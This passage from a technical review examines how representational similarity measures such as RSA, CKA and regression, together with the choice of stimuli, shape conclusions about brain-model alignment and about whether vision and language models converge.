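RSA and regression both count features that may be irrelevant to recognising an object. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) tried to exclude these in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They found the direction in each system's activity that best separates two categories, such as cars and chairs. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which is higher, for example, when the image looks more clearly like a car. They then correlated two systems' decision variables across images.

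They did this separately within each category, so two systems had to match on which cars looked most like chairs, not just separate cars from chairs. The eight categories formed 28 pairs, which gave 56 correlations to average, two for each pair.

They also corrected for noise by splitting each system's neurons or units in half. If two systems correlate at 0.3 and the halves of each system correlate at 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

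The brain data were responses to 3,200 images from 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two macaques.

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet-1k with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to resist adversarial images with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |

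Among the 43 ImageNet networks, those with higher accuracy resembled the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70. Yamins and colleagues had found the reverse in 2014, when networks that categorised objects better also predicted IT better.

The new measure may not have caused the reversal, because the networks changed too. The networks of 2014 were much less accurate, and Qian and colleagues note that the rise in Brain-Score with accuracy had levelled off among the best models. Ahlert and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which more accurate ImageNet models tended to match IT worse. Diaz (2025) used RSA on human brain scans and found that AlexNet, from 2012, matched or beat newer models in every region tested. Results from several measures therefore suggest that greater accuracy no longer makes vision models more brain-like. Qian and colleagues left a systematic comparison with RSA and regression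 to future work.

Their own evidence is also limited. The 0.57 figure comes from a single pair of monkeys, and many of the 43 networks belong to the same few families, so they are not 43 independent cases.

Qian and colleagues explained one disagreement between measures. Earlier studies of error consistency, which measures whether two systems make mistakes on the same images, had found that networks agreed with one another far more than people did, and that networks trained on more data were more like people. Qian and colleagues reanalysed the behavioural data and found that error consistency was low whenever two systems differed greatly in accuracy. The earlier studies had also added up the probabilities of related ImageNet classes to get each network's answer, which biased the networks towards certain answers. When Qian and colleagues fitted a new classifier instead, error consistency largely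 agreed with their own measure.

### What a good prediction shows

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argue that predicting brain activity does not show that a network is similar to the brain. A network could predict IT activity from features that merely occur in the images alongside the ones IT uses.

Malhotra and Bowers tested this on one of Brain-Score's IT datasets, in which monkeys saw objects on random backgrounds. They fitted the regression with Brain-Score's code and set aside 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, the network and the monkey saw the same image. In the swap condition, the network saw the same object in the same pose but on a different background. For all four networks, the regression explained less than half as much variance in the swap condition as in the control. They concluded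 that much of the score came from the backgrounds, although Brain-Score presents it as a measure of object recognition.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* replies that IT responds to more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. This objection to the experiment is strong, because even a perfect copy of the monkey's IT would predict worse if it saw a different background, provided that IT responds to backgrounds. A fairer test would use one monkey's responses to predict the other's with the backgrounds swapped, and check whether the networks lose more accuracy than the monkey does.

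The experiment still shows that the IT score does not measure object recognition alone. The reply also does not answer the more general argument about correlated features, because the similarity between two monkeys cannot show which features a network uses. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* adds a case in which the most predictive models contradicted key properties of the neural circuit. It argues that the field adopted predictivity as a proxy for model quality without defining what makes a model good.

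A more modest defence of prediction is that a high score on new images shows that weighted sums of the model's units can recover the information in the neurons' responses, whether or not the brain computed it in the same way. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) describes linear predictivity as the most information overlap that a linear map can achieve. Researchers can also use such a model to design images that should drive particular neurons strongly, then show them to the animal. If the neurons respond as predicted, the evidence goes beyond correlations in a fixed set of images.

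### The same geometry from differently organised neurons

RSA, CKA and Procrustes do not depend on a fitted regression, but they can miss differences in how responses are distributed across neurons. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* distinguishes this distribution from how the population as a whole arranges stimuli. It plots each neuron as a point, where the usual approach plots each stimulus, and neurons that respond similarly to the stimuli lie close together. In the mouse retina, these points form separate clusters that correspond to known cell types, whereas in mouse V1 they form a continuum.

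One team trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra training goal clustered neurons that preferred the same digit, which made the neurons specialise. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. The team then measured how similar the ordinary networks were to one another and how similar the clustered networks were to the ordinary ones, using 20 random seeds for each type.

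| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the arrangement of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last row uses Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between neurons within each population and searches for the best correspondence between the two. It was the only one of these four measures to detect the change. The change also slightly affected behaviour. Accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 31.8 per cent in the ordinary networks and 28.2 per cent in the clustered ones.

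The result arises partly because measures such as CKA and Procrustes are invariant to rotation. Soft matching might have detected the specialists, but the study did not include it.

The team also sampled neurons from populations in the mouse retina and visual cortex in two ways. One kind of sample spread across the whole range of neurons, and the other came from a few tight clusters. Both scored close to the maximum against the full population on nearly every measure. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment, since a sample should resemble its population if many neurons carry overlapping information. The organisation of the neurons may not matter to someone who wants a model with the same geometry as V1, but a high RSA or CKA score cannot support a claim that the model's units have the same functions as V1's neurons.

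### Findings that hold under several measures

Several broad conclusions about models and brains hold under more than one measure. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* cites studies of rodent entorhinal cortex, human auditory cortex, and macaque and human visual cortex. In each, linear regression and measures that need no regression led to similar conclusions about which architectures and training goals make models more brain-like. These comparisons are mostly between broad classes of model, where differences are large.

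*Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that the dimensions of activity that different networks share also tend to be the ones that match human brain scans. The pattern was highly consistent across flexible mappings (ridge regression and unpenalized regression) and a strict one (one-to-one matching with no reweighting).

Agreement between RSA and CKA is less surprising, because the two are closely related. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* found that both measures were highest between higher visual cortex and the middle-to-deep layers of AlexNet. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, the regional maps of similarity between people's brains computed with Pearson-based RSA and with CKA correlated at 0.91.

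*Contravariance Theory* helps explain why even these two measures can disagree about particular models. It proves that once both are adjusted for how strongly and how often each system repeats a feature, their scores approach 1 together as a match becomes perfect. When the match is far from perfect, the scores can diverge because the measures discard different information. Most models are still far from a perfect match with the brain, and Höfling and colleagues observe that there are many more ways to match it poorly than to match it well.

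Repeating an analysis with a second measure is also only a partial check if it keeps choices made with the first. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) used regression for its main results, then used RSA and CKA to repeat its analysis of how brain similarity changes with scale. To save computation, it kept the layers it had chosen with regression. RSA or CKA might have matched a brain region to a different layer, which could have changed the ranking of the models.

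## Does the choice of measure decide whether AI systems are converging?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks would be learning about the world that casts them. If the hypothesis is right, a language model trained only on text should, as it improves, arrange descriptions of scenes more like a vision model arranges photographs of them.

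Whether the published scores support the claim that AI systems are converging depends heavily on the measure. In the standard test, better language models overlap more with vision models in which items they place close together. The trend is much weaker for overall geometry after the scores are corrected for chance, and researchers dispute whether the correction itself weakens it.

### What the hypothesis predicts and what the first tests measured

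Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealized case, for a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. After ideal training, the inner product of its responses to observations a and b is

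⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

The fraction is 2 if a and b occur together twice as often as they would by chance. If every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, with no loss of information, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. A vision network and a language network would then have the same inner products apart from the constant, which cancels when we convert inner products to distances, so every distance would be the same in both networks.

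*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the evidence concerned a much weaker kind of agreement. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours, with ten neighbours for each item. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely.

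The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Even well-matched models therefore shared an average of about 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, which the researchers tried first, showed only a very weak trend toward convergence, even among models of the same kind of data. The paper argues that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When the researchers restricted CKA to each item's nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. The argument is reasonable, but they settled on a nearest-neighbour measure after seeing that CKA showed little convergence.

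### The trend after correction for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, again on 1,024 captioned images. They calibrated each score by shuffling which caption went with which image. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ranking by capability.

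| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (4 vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, while the reverse is not true. The result for neighbours is clear, but the result for global measures is less certain because, with only 12 language models, a correlation of 0.45 could reflect either no trend or a moderate one.

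In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have removed the trend, because the layers with the highest chance scores can set the threshold for the whole model. Within the LLaMA family, which has only four sizes, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They predicted this drop from the features of each model separately. When they fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of the language model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

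Their explanation fits debiased CKA less well, because that measure's average chance score is zero for every pair of layers, yet its trend disappeared completely. The threshold also depends on how widely the shuffled scores vary, so layers with more variable scores could still distort the result.

All 204 pairs scored above chance even on the global measures, so a missing trend doesn't mean that the models are unrelated. Wang and colleagues, two of whom proposed the original hypothesis, later reported a debiased CKA of 0.41 between a language model, Qwen3-14B, and a vision model, DINOv2. They asked the language model to imagine the scene in each caption and averaged its activity over the text it generated. When they used its activity on the prompt instead, the score was 0.18. The measure, models and images were the same, so how researchers extract a representation can matter as much as how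 they compare it. The comparison doesn't test whether larger models match better.

### Which items are close, and how close they are

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the distances between neighbours. They used CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which counts only pairs of items that are extremely close. The scores were near 1 before calibration, but near zero for most pairs of models afterwards. They concluded that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

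The kernel in this test may have been too narrow to detect similarity between different images. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 is about 0.8. If the responses have unit length, a kernel of width 0.1 gives such a pair a value of about two billionths. Nearly every image would then count as similar only to itself, which would explain the high raw scores and the lack of any signal after calibration.

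*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You and colleagues, tests distances more directly. It notes that a nearest-neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways, because it is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For 1,024 images the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

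Across the same 204 pairs of models, spanning-tree scores rose with capability and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour scores. You and colleagues then added a requirement that the distances agree. They rescaled each model's distances and gave each shared link a weight of

exp( −|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / τ )

A smaller τ makes the requirement stricter.

| τ | Weight for a 10% mismatch | Nearest-neighbour score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
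|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The drop to about 6 per cent partly reflects how strict the test is. With τ at 0.01, even a 1 per cent mismatch removes most of a link's weight, and few people would expect a vision model and a language model to agree that closely. The change in the trend is more informative, because the advantage of more capable models shrank as the requirement became stricter. Tests within model families confirmed this for both measures, and the pattern was similar in 143 pairs of video and language models. You et al. conclude that models converge on relational structure (which items are linked) much more than on metric geometry (the distances themselves).

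Their claim that this structure is global is weaker, because the spanning tree mostly repeats the local result. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left that link out, adding it and removing a longer link from the resulting loop would give a shorter tree. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with model size.

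### Larger test sets and newer models

An image's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 are the closest 1 per cent, but they may not be very similar to it. An image of a lighthouse might have a beach among its neighbours because the set contains few other lighthouses. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the pool of images and captions from which neighbours could be drawn. The nearest-neighbour score between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

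Ten nearest neighbours are a much smaller fraction of 15 million items than of a small set, so the test becomes stricter as the set grows. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the closest 1 per cent of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the set grew. With a million items, better language models also matched DINOv2 more closely under this rule, but not when the number of neighbours stayed at ten.

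*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall at least partly to this change in scale. The change makes the test harder, but the failure still matters, because pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Vision and language models agree about broad groupings but, on present evidence, mostly disagree about finer ones. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are among the broad groupings.

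Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, including recent ones. It partly continued when they ranked the models by the 2024 study's benchmarks that are closest to predicting text, but not when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The vision model may have limited the similarity, since DINOv2 did not improve along with the language models, although the result was similar for all four sizes of DINOv2.

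They suspect that each model builds its own version of the world from its training data. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the perceptual world that an animal's senses create.

### How noise in the training data affects similarity

Networks may also become more alike simply because they learn from cleaner or more plentiful data. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets with the same underlying pattern but different random noise. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples, not the number of stimuli in the comparison. Umar and Laio measured similarity by how well an item's nearest neighbour in one network predicted which items were close to it in the other.

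For a simple two-layer linear network, they derived the similarity mathematically. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, and let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation between the two learned representations is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

| Signal-to-noise ratio | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
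|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Reducing noise always makes the networks more alike, but adding data can make them less alike. At α = 1, each network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Because each network's representation then adapts to its own noise, the similarity falls to zero. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks, and in convolutional networks trained on separate sets of small photographs, although there the similarity did not fall to zero. Replacing some of the photographs' labels with random ones made the networks less alike.

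In the linear case with plenty of data, networks trained at different noise levels had the same test error but different degrees of similarity. This counts against treating similarity as a by-product of competence. It also suggests a more modest explanation for convergence, that networks become alike because they learn whatever is consistent across their training sets. That could include a shared bias, such as the same wrong labels in every dataset, which could lead the networks to make the same mistakes.

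The study doesn't show that this explains the trend in large models. Its networks were small, those in each comparison had learned the same task, and it didn't compare image networks with text networks.

### What carries over from one model to another

Even complete agreement between models would not settle the Platonic part of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data share structure, but argues that their representations cannot converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures based on covariation cannot determine what a representation is about. If a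 pattern of activity appears for dogs and for foxes at dusk, a similarity score cannot show whether the pattern stands for "dog" or for "dog or fox".

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its outputs, have a more practical concern. They hope that a finding about one model will apply to others. For example, a direction in one model's activity that separates true statements from false ones might have a counterpart in another model. Different kinds of agreement would support different parts of this hope:

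- If two models share neighbours, a label that fits a group of items in one model will probably fit a similar group in the other. At the scores found between vision and language models, this holds only for broad groups.
- If two models agree on every distance, a single rotation (or reflection) maps the items in one onto the items in the other. A direction that separates those items in the first model then has an exact counterpart in the second.
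- Neither kind of agreement shows that the two models use the matching directions in the same way, or use them at all.

A vision model might group photographs of harbours by the texture of the water, while a language model might group their captions because words such as "ferry" and "quay" appear in the same articles. The two models' neighbour lists could match perfectly. Removing the water-texture feature would break up the vision model's group, but the language model would have no such feature.

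Many interpretability methods rely on a different assumption from the one behind similarity scores. Dictionary learning, for example, breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that this assumes the shared representation is sparse, whereas the usual comparisons assume that models' representations match after changes such as shifts, rescaling and rotation. Evidence for one assumption therefore doesn't necessarily support the other.

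Findings are more likely to carry over from one language model to another, since models trained on the same kind of data kept much higher neighbour scores on the large test sets. Huh and colleagues also cite two studies that offer more direct evidence than similarity scores. Dravid and colleagues found individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer and got good results on captioning and questions about images. The second result shows that the language model could use the vision model's information, but not that the two models had computed it in the same way.

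A researcher could test whether a finding about one model also holds in another by fitting a map between the two models' activity on one set of inputs, then using it to transfer a direction from the first model to the second. If the finding holds, changing the second model's activity along that direction should affect its outputs on new inputs in the same way as changing the first model's activity along the original direction.

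## How much depends on the stimuli rather than the measure?

Much of the evidence on whether vision and language models are converging comes from sets of about a thousand captioned images, and the scores could have been different with other images. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) ranked images by how much vision models disagree about them. With the same measure, keeping only the images with little disagreement raised the match between vision and language models, nearly doubling it in the largest case.

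Before calculating a similarity score, researchers choose which stimuli to include and whether each row of the response matrix stands for one stimulus or a group, such as all the pictures of dogs. RSA, CKA, Procrustes and regression all start from the finished matrix, so arguments about invariance can't settle which rows it should have. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that researchers rarely report how they made either decision.

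### Different features, same distances

Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is, and another only to its shape. If the stimuli are glossy balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will represent the balloons and light bulbs as similar and the dogs as different. Their RSA score will be high even though they respond to different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022).

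The first demonstration used two artificial systems. In one, the similarity of two stimuli depended on the straight-line distance between them in a two-dimensional input space, and in the other on the angle between them. The stimuli formed two clusters.

| Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres | Correlation of the two systems' tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 | High |
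| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1.00 | Low |

The distance-based system separates the clusters in both datasets. The angle-based system separates them only in the first, because the centres in the second lie in the same direction. Neither system changed between the two rows, so the drop in correlation comes entirely from the stimuli.

Dujmović and colleagues then tried the same thing with trained networks. They added one coloured pixel to each of thousands of small photographs, at a position that depended on the photograph's category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in an ordinary network. A network trained on these images learned to use only the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and close to chance when it was missing. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about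 as high as between two ordinary networks. With other pixel positions, the score was much lower.

The team repeated the manipulation with recordings from macaque IT cortex, placing a small white patch on each image so that the distances between patches matched the distances between categories in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch then matched IT as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

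This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the team used the monkeys' own data to position the patches. Their last experiment avoids that problem. The team used the human IT data from the 2008 comparison of people and monkeys, but placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Again, the pixel-reading network matched the IT data as well as an ordinary network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Colour, texture or any other feature whose differences follow the same hierarchy could have the same effect.

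In both brain experiments, however, the networks saw the marked images while the monkeys and people had seen the originals. A confound in a real study would have to be present in the images that both systems saw. Dujmović and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether such confounds explain any published score. Their experiments still show that two systems can have a high RSA score while relying on completely different features, so a shared mechanism cannot be inferred from the score alone.

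One possible reply is holism, the philosophical view that a representation is just a pattern of similarities. On this view, two systems with the same pattern represent the stimuli in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even a holist should worry when the similarity between two unchanged systems varies with the test images. Holism also doesn't address what many neuroscientists want to know, such as whether a visual system identifies objects by shape or by surface.

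### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Some of the agreement between two systems may already be present in the stimuli. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, and even a random network will usually give them similar responses. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing this part before comparing the systems. They compute a table K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs and fit it to each system's own table K:

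K = αK₀ + remainder

The coefficient α makes the remainder as small as possible. The RSA version correlates the two systems' remainders. The CKA version adjusts each remainder to make it a valid Gram matrix before comparing them.

For example, suppose each system's table combines an input part of size 3 with a part of size 1 that is unrelated to the inputs or the other system. The cosine between the tables is 0.9. After the subtraction, it is 0.

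In the first layer of an image network, ordinary CKA was 0.99 between two networks with random noise added to their weights, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images. The corrected scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair scored as more similar, as one would expect.

The correction helped less in deeper layers. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on one large set of photographs with 50 networks trained on a smaller set, and checked whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA detected every related pair, while ordinary CKA detected none or 28 per cent, depending on how the team made the random networks. In the last four blocks, neither version detected more than 4 per cent. The correction also barely improved the correlation between similarity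 and differences in accuracy on corrupted images, which rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

One reason may be that the method assumes the inputs affect the similarities additively, which is less plausible after many nonlinear layers. The correction would not solve the pixel problem either, since moving one pixel hardly changes the distance between two photographs. And if two networks both preserve the similarities in their inputs, they do have something in common, and whether to remove it depends on the research question.

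### Vowels as an outside standard

These experiments show that stimuli can change a score, but in most domains nobody knows the correct arrangement of the stimuli. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in speech. Since the 1950s, phoneticians have described vowels by two resonances of the vocal tract, which vary with the height of the tongue and how far back it is. Standard signal processing can recover both from a recording. Each vowel therefore has a position on a plane, and the distances between vowels give a table that does not depend on the models under test.

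They used recordings in 15 languages, which ranged from 5 vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). For each of 27 representations, they averaged the activity over all instances of each vowel and computed the distances between vowels. They then used RSA with Spearman correlation to compare these distances with those on the plane.

| Representation | Median score across languages |
|---|---|
| The standard compared with itself | 1.00 |
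| Pretrained speech and audio models (8) | 0.90 |
| Spectral features computed without learning (3) | 0.85 |
| Neural audio codecs, which compress sound (4) | 0.84 |
| Raw vocal-tract resonances (1) | 0.76 |
| Untrained networks (9) | 0.50 |
| An image network given pictures of the sound (2 versions) | 0.33 |

The scale gives the numbers a meaning that similarity scores usually lack. Pretrained models beat spectral features by 0.047, which is 9.4 per cent of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect match.

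The choice of measure made little difference to this comparison. The gap was 8.7 per cent of the equivalent distance under linear CKA and 6.7 per cent under Procrustes. The three measures ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement arose because trained and untrained networks are easy to tell apart. Without the untrained networks and the image network, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

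The choice of vowels mattered much more. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of the English vowels at each of several sizes and, for each subset, measured the gap between one speech model and one set of spectral features.

| Vowel categories in the subset | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
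| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | |

If two researchers each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, while the effect they were trying to measure was only 0.0545. Increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed the average gap by 0.005.

The number of categories hardly affects the average result, but it largely determines how far a single study can differ from that average. Five vowels give only ten distances to rank. If the gaps followed a normal curve, about a third of the five-vowel subsets would put the spectral features ahead of the speech model, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the 20-vowel subsets. Part of this improvement arises simply because any two subsets of 20 drawn from 28 vowels must share at least 12.

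Researchers do not pick vowels at random. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the subsets with vowels about as spread out as those of real languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which was still twice the size of the effect.

Other decisions about the stimuli favoured some systems over others. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that such a filter would do the most damage where it removed the most unbalanced selection of vowels, but damage and imbalance were almost uncorrelated across languages (0.12). A researcher would therefore have to rerun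 the comparison with several duration thresholds to find out whether the threshold matters.

### Which conclusions held

Rankings of models were more stable than the gaps between models. The table covers only English and gives the rank correlation between two rankings of the 16 representations left after excluding the untrained networks and the image network.

| What changed between the rankings | Rank correlation |
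|---|---|
| Which 20 vowels | 0.92 |
| Which 14 vowels | 0.84 |
| The measure, from RSA to Procrustes | 0.64 |
| Which 5 vowels | 0.31 |

With 14 vowels or more, switching the measure changed the models' ranking more than switching the vowels did. The paper's subtitle, *What You Compare Beats How You Compare It*, is right about the size of the gap, but right about the ranking only for small sets of vowels, such as those of Spanish, Mandarin and Polish, which have between five and eight.

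Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the 15 languages by how far a speech model outperformed spectral features, but the ranking changed considerably when they changed the minimum vowel length or the distance formula. The new rankings correlated with the original at only 0.51 and 0.52, respectively. With 15 languages these figures are imprecise, but they are low enough to cast doubt on claims that a multilingual model represents one language better than another.

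### Do the results carry over to images and language?

The figure of 0.146 applies to five English vowels and one pair of representations, and there is no reason to expect the same number for other stimuli or representations. Khaous and Wisniewski tested the choice of categories only for speech. Their one experiment on images tested the choice of layer.

The macaque experiment by Dujmović and colleagues averaged 3,200 images into 8 categories, which leaves 28 distances, so its closest parallel is with other studies that average over categories. A study that treats 1,000 photographs separately has 499,500 distances. Replacing some of those photographs with others of the same kind should change the result little, though using a different kind of photograph could change it more.

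*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. A pair of models' CKA score often changed from one dataset to another, especially if it was mid-range. As in the vowel result, the ranking of pairs by score was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets. Datasets of varied everyday objects gave results consistent with one another, while medical images and pictures of aircraft agreed poorly with most other datasets.

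The link between similarity and performance also depended on the images. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models that performed about equally well tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well without having similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis may hold for some datasets and not for others.

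There is less evidence for language. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares 16 language models on five kinds of text, including ordinary sentences, paraphrases and scrambled words. Each experiment has its own RSA baseline, based on the sentences and group of models it uses, so scores can be compared within an experiment but not necessarily between experiments.

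*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) resamples the stimuli and the participants together to show how much a comparison of models would vary with new people and new stimuli of the same kind. But resampling cannot reveal a confound that runs through the whole collection, such as every shiny object being round, because every resampled set will have it too.

### Designing stimuli that make models disagree

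If two models predict the same distances for a set of stimuli, every measure based on those distances gives them the same score against the brain. Telling them apart requires different stimuli, such as a shiny dog or a matt balloon.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed a way to generate such stimuli automatically. To separate two models that recognise handwritten digits, they started from random noise and adjusted the image until model A saw a 7 and model B saw a 3. The adjustments maximized

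min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if each model is confident of its own digit and rejects the other's. A person who looks at the image cannot agree with both models, so the answer must count against at least one. Often it counted against both, because the image looked like no digit at all.

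Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the method to RSA in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They treated each of six face-processing networks in turn as the true model of human judgements, and adjusted computer-generated faces to increase its lead over the best of the other five. People then arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. The controversial faces singled out a best network, whereas randomly chosen faces and faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences did not. The best network had been trained to infer the settings of the program that drew the faces, although Golan and colleagues note that it had an advantage because the test faces came from the same program.

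In a larger study of 864 participants, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result depended on the kind of face. They again found no significant differences between six networks on random computer-generated faces seen from the front, and clear differences on controversial ones. The network that recovered the program's settings remained among the best when the faces were shown at different angles. But on photorealistic faces from a different generator, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best, even with randomly chosen faces. Controversial stimuli make it easier to see which model is best on one kind of image, but a different model may be best on another.

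Scores on controversial stimuli also cannot be used as general measures of a model's quality, because the images are designed to exaggerate differences between models. Golan, Guo and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare models with one another. Because the method searches for disagreement among the candidate models, it can also miss a mistake they all share. If all six networks relied on skin texture where people rely on the shape of the face, the procedure would not favour images that reveal this. An experimenter who suspected it would have to vary texture and shape separately. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, call for more RSA studies of this kind, in which researchers use a theory about what the brain relies on to decide how to vary the images.

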